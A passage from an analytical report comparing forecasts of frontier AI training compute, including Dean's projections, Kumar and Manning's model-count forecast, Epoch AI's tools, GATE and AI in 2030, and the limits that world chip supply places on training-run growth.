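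A difference in units explains more of the gap. Denain and Wu measured dollars, but if OpenAI's power figures are right, its final runs took about 12% of its chip time in 2024. The two figures to compare are then 22% and 12%, instead of 40% and 7%. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the remaining difference, because it uses 8% of the year's compute in Dean's account but very little in Denain and Wu's.

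Different categories and units can explain most of the disagreement about 2024, but the runs in the forecast are oversized because Dean gives the entire training share to a single model.

Dean calls the section on usage "a best guess not an informed forecast", but describes the sections on the world's stock and its distribution as uncertain but informed. The best-supported usage figure is the one for serving. He calculated that 75,000 H100s could process about 2 trillion tokens a day for customers, and found this roughly consistent with a public statement by OpenAI's chief executive about how much text the company generated. He offers no similar check for the 4% that goes to experiments.

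It therefore makes sense to keep Dean's totals but replace his training share. In his projection, the lab averages 5.3 million H100-equivalents during Agent-2's training period and performs about 5e28 FLOP. If 4% of that went to the largest run, the run would use about 2e27 FLOP instead of 2e28.

### Dividing training compute among models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the compute thresholds used in regulation, such as the EU's 1e25 FLOP. The forecast depends on the size of the largest run, which determines the sizes of all the others.

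Kumar and Manning first project that the total compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They get this rate by averaging Dean's estimate of 3.4-fold a year, which they give three times the weight, with the 6.3-fold a year at which the training compute of notable models grew from 2017 to 2023. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They took these shares from Dean too, but didn't use his final share of 20%, which they thought too aggressive.

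Next, they assume that the year's largest model gets between 5% and 50% of this training compute, drawing the share at random with a middle value of about 16%. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute in 2020, while Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, accounted for 15% of that year's.

Kumar and Manning's figure is the largest model's share of the training compute for released models across the whole industry, so it mainly measures how concentrated the industry is. If the largest model takes 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale, compared with up to 20 if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning favor the lower half of the range because they expect more developers to reach the frontier. Their figure can't replace a lab's annual run share, which is calculated from a total that excludes other labs but includes serving and experiments.

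The rest of the compute is divided by a rule that they fitted to the data for 2017 to 2023. The fraction of training compute spent on models of size $m$ or smaller is

$$A(m) = \left(\frac{m}{m_{\max}}\right)^k$$

where $m_{\max}$ is the size of the largest run and $k$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. If $k$ is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and models between 10 and 100 times smaller than the largest get 9%. The program then draws models at random from each size range until it has used up that range's compute.

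### How the count depends on the largest run's share

When $k$ is 1, the rule leads to a simple formula for the number of models. Let $X$ be the total training compute in a year and $s$ the largest model's share, so the largest run is $sX$. The compute spent on models between sizes $m$ and $m + dm$ is $X\,dm/(sX)$, or $dm/s$. Dividing by $m$ gives the number of models in that range, and adding up all the ranges above a threshold $\theta$ gives

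$$n(\theta) = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{sX}{\theta}$$

The table applies this to a year with 1e28 FLOP of training compute.

| Largest model's share | Largest run | Models above 1e26 FLOP | Models above 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5e26 FLOP | 32 | 0 |
| 50% | 5e27 FLOP | 8 | 3 |

When the largest run gets a small share of the compute, the rest is spread over many models, so more of them exceed a low threshold. But the largest run is then smaller, so there may be no models above a high threshold. Kumar and Manning tested a different distribution for the share, which raised its middle value from 16% to about 28%. With this change, the median number of models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 fell from 165 to 137, while the number above 1e28 FLOP rose from 3 to 4.

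The formula also explains one of Kumar and Manning's main findings, that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest. Setting $\theta$ to a tenth of the largest run gives a count of $\ln(10)/s$, which doesn't depend on total compute. At a 16% share, that is about 14 models. The count stays stable because Kumar and Manning use the same range of shares every year, so its stability isn't independent evidence that the industry will stay equally concentrated.

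They don't forecast the size of the largest run, but their inputs give an estimate. Training compute in the database was 1.35e26 FLOP in 2023. If it grows 4.1-fold a year, it reaches 9.3e27 FLOP in 2026, and a largest run using 16% of that would take 1.5e27 FLOP. This fits their median forecast of two models above 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The same calculation gives about 1.9e28 FLOP for 2028, after adjusting for training's lower share of compute.

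The figure for 2026 is just above the range estimated for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, so this method has done better than Dean's so far. Kumar and Manning didn't need to estimate any lab's experiments, because they started from the compute of models that developers had released. All the observed counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within their 90% intervals, but this test of the method is less convincing than it looks, because they had fitted the model partly to data from those years.

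### Extrapolating the trend in the largest run

Epoch AI forecasts the same kind of count with a tool published in May 2025, but projects the largest run directly. The tool multiplies the money invested in the run's hardware by the computing speed a dollar buys and the length of the run. It doesn't require an estimate of any lab's compute stock or the share used for training.

In the median scenario, the cost of the largest cluster about triples each year and reaches $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 with its server and networking costs $24,000 to $48,000, and expects computing speed per dollar to grow about 30% a year. Training runs last 100 days at first and get about 13% longer each year.

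These inputs imply that the largest run of 2030 would use roughly 1.5e29 FLOP. At the middle of the price range, $200 billion would have bought about 5.9 million H100s in 2023. After six and a half years of improvement, the same amount would buy the equivalent of about 32 million. The estimate assumes that the run uses all of these chips for 184 days at 30% utilization.

Epoch AI also runs a conservative scenario, in which spending on the largest cluster levels off and reaches $30 billion by 2030, and an aggressive one in which it reaches about $1 trillion. It estimates the number of smaller models from the distribution of model sizes since 2010, adjusted for how many models it expects near the frontier.

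The two forecasts are close at first. By the end of 2026, Epoch AI's median is about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning's is 24. A year later the medians are 80 and 47. The gap is probably partly because Kumar and Manning assume that a smaller share of compute will go to training from 2027, while Epoch AI does not.

In Epoch AI's median scenario, all models together use about five times the training compute of the largest. This implies a share of about 20% for the largest, close to the middle of Kumar and Manning's range. The share results from the scenario's other assumptions, so it can't be used to check how labs divide their chips.

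Epoch AI checked whether the world would have enough electricity. The first version of the tool required too much power in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered its figure for the cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. Even after the cut, training the models in the median scenario takes about 1 GW in 2026 and 50 GW in 2030. Epoch AI expects the world to have around 100 GW of AI capacity that year, and cites an estimate of 11 GW for 2024.

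The median scenario requires the share of the world's AI power used to train notable models to rise from less than a tenth to about half. Epoch AI considers this feasible if roughly half of all capacity goes to training. That leaves the other half for serving, recommender systems and experiments, but OpenAI's experiments and other development work cost about nine times as much as its final runs in 2024. Final runs can't take half of the world's compute unless that ratio falls a great deal.

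### Choosing the split inside an economic model

*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. The model treats the world as one economy run by a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who invests to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner's choices include how much to invest in chips and research, and how to divide compute between training and inference.

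Compute in this model means effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More training lets AI perform a wider range of tasks, and more inference lets more copies of the AI work at once. The model also includes the trade between training and inference. If $C_T$ is the size of the largest run and $\iota$ is how much extra inference the AI uses on a task, its capability is equivalent to a run of size

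$$C_T \times \iota^{1/m}$$

where $m$ is between about 1 and 2. With $m = 2$, using 100 times as much inference is worth a tenfold increase in training.

The rule for the largest run is very simple:

$$\frac{dC_T}{dt} = D(t)$$

where $D(t)$ is the compute the planner gives to training at time $t$. All training compute goes into one run, which never ends and never starts over. There are no rival labs, smaller models or failed runs. Investment in software research makes compute more efficient, but the model counts it in money, so experiments don't compete with the training run for chips.

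*GATE* justifies the continuous run by arguing that compute grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. If training compute grows fourfold a year, three-quarters of the run comes from the last 12 months. If we ignore software improvements, the run at the end of the year is then 1.33 times that year's entire training compute. Assuming a continuous run may be harmless for studying economic growth over decades, but it would greatly overestimate the size of a lab's next training run.

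The planner's choice also depends on how much more automation extra training brings. *GATE* models this with the "FLOP gap" from Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff (the transition from AI with modest economic effects to AI that can do nearly all work). The gap is the factor by which effective compute must grow over that transition. A larger gap makes automation more gradual, so a given increase in training automates fewer tasks and is worth less to the planner.

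Kumar and Manning report that *GATE* gives training 90% of compute in 2024 and 2025, and 70% from 2026 to 2028. They suggest that these shares may be so much higher than Dean's 40% partly because they include experiments. Judging by the equations, the shares may also be higher because the model has only two uses for compute and its planner picks the split that would be best for the whole economy, which doesn't have to match any lab's accounts.

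When Kumar and Manning used these shares in their own forecast, the median number of models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 221. The increase is modest given the large change in training compute, because the count depends on the logarithm of total training compute.

### The limit set by world compute growth

Every forecast of fast growth in training runs depends on growth in the world's supply of chips. A run can grow faster than the supply for a while, if the lab takes a rising share of the world's compute or the run takes a rising share of the lab's:

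$$g_{\text{run}} = g_{\text{world}} \times g_{\text{lab}} \times g_{\text{share}}$$

The terms on the right are the yearly growth factors of the world's stock, the lab's share of that stock, and the annual run share. The equation assumes that utilization stays the same.

Epoch AI argues that the leading labs have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share grew by about a third. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. If these growth rates continue, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

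The limit comes sooner if the other leading labs grow as fast. The five labs together had between 38 and 51% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, by the estimates given earlier. If each grew fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, their combined share would reach 100% between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, because much of the world's compute is committed under long-term contracts and other companies need some of it.

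Once the labs' shares of the world's compute stop rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year, even as chips of a given speed get cheaper. It puts that spending at already close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, and thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

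The table shows how much this matters for a run that starts at 4e26 FLOP in 2025, as in OpenAI's ordinary case. Two of the rows halve the run share, the same fall Dean projects for training runs between 2026 and late 2027. The lower world growth rate, 2.3-fold a year, comes from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind.

| World stock | Lab's share of it | Annual run share | Run's growth per year | Largest run in 2028 |
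|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | Rises by a third each year | Constant | 4.0-fold | 2.6e28 FLOP |
| Triples each year | Constant | Constant | 3.0-fold | 1.1e28 FLOP |
| Triples each year | Constant | Halves by 2028 | 2.4-fold | 5.4e27 FLOP |
| Grows 2.3-fold each year | Constant | Constant | 2.3-fold | 4.9e27 FLOP |
| Grows 2.3-fold each year | Constant | Halves by 2028 | 1.8-fold | 2.4e27 FLOP |

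The run grows in every row. With the world's stock of compute tripling each year and the lab's share of it constant, the run would shrink only if its share of the lab's compute fell by more than two-thirds a year. But the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than ten after three years, so a forecaster who extrapolates the past growth of training runs makes a strong assumption about all three terms.

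A lab could also delay the slowdown by raising the largest run's share of its compute. In the ordinary case, the largest run uses about 16% of OpenAI's chips for 90 days. If it used all of the 50% assigned to development, it would be 3.1 times as large. Raising the share gradually to 50% would let the run keep growing fourfold a year for about four years while OpenAI's total compute grew only threefold a year. But by the end, OpenAI would have no chips left for experiments during the run.

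### Projecting the trend to 2030

*AI in 2030* assumes that training runs will keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The largest would reach 1e29 FLOP by 2030, about a thousand times the compute of the leading models when Epoch AI wrote the report. The report also projects that inference compute will grow at about the same rate, because labs can trade one kind of compute for the other, so serving models wouldn't crowd out training.

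According to the report, this is faster than the growth of the world's installed capacity, but a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of that capacity while it is under way, so the share has room to rise.

That room could run out quickly. If the world's capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, it will be 64 times as large after five years. If the largest run grows a thousandfold in that time and lasts no longer than before, its share of capacity has to rise about 16-fold, from 2.5% to 39%. If capacity triples each year instead, the run needs only about 10%. A 39% share would be huge for one lab, let alone one run, but a lab with a fifth of the world's compute could plausibly reach 10% by giving half of it to the run.

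So far there is no clear sign that the largest run's share of world capacity is rising. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining cluster was equivalent to at least about 250,000 H100s, or about 2% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025. That is slightly less than the figure in *AI in 2030*, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates of world capacity may cover different chips. If the share stays at 2%, the largest training runs will grow only as fast as world capacity, unless they also last longer or use their chips more fully.

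### The models compared

In the table, the main test for 2026 is the estimate of 7e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP for Astra's pretraining. The figures for Kumar and Manning and for the model-count tool were calculated above from their inputs.

| Model | Main inputs | How it allocates compute to the largest run | Largest run | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | World stock, lab's share, training share | The lab's whole training share goes to one run | 4e27 FLOP by February 2026; 2e28 by March 2027 | Lab totals close to later estimates; runs several times too large |
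| Kumar and Manning | Growth in total compute, share for released models | 5 to 50% of the industry's training compute for released models | About 1.5e27 in 2026; 1.9e28 in 2028 | Close to the estimates for 2026; later years assume compute keeps growing about fourfold |
| Epoch AI's model-count tool | Investment, speed per dollar, length of run | No rule; the result is about 20% of all training compute | About 1.5e29 in 2030 | Needs training to take about half of the world's AI power |
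| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* | Past growth of training runs | Training and inference grow at the same rate | 1e29 by 2030 | Needs a rising share of world capacity, which Astra doesn't show |
| *GATE* | Investment, returns to automation | A planner sets training's share, and all of it goes to one run | Depends on the user's settings | Describes a whole economy, so no lab's run can test it |
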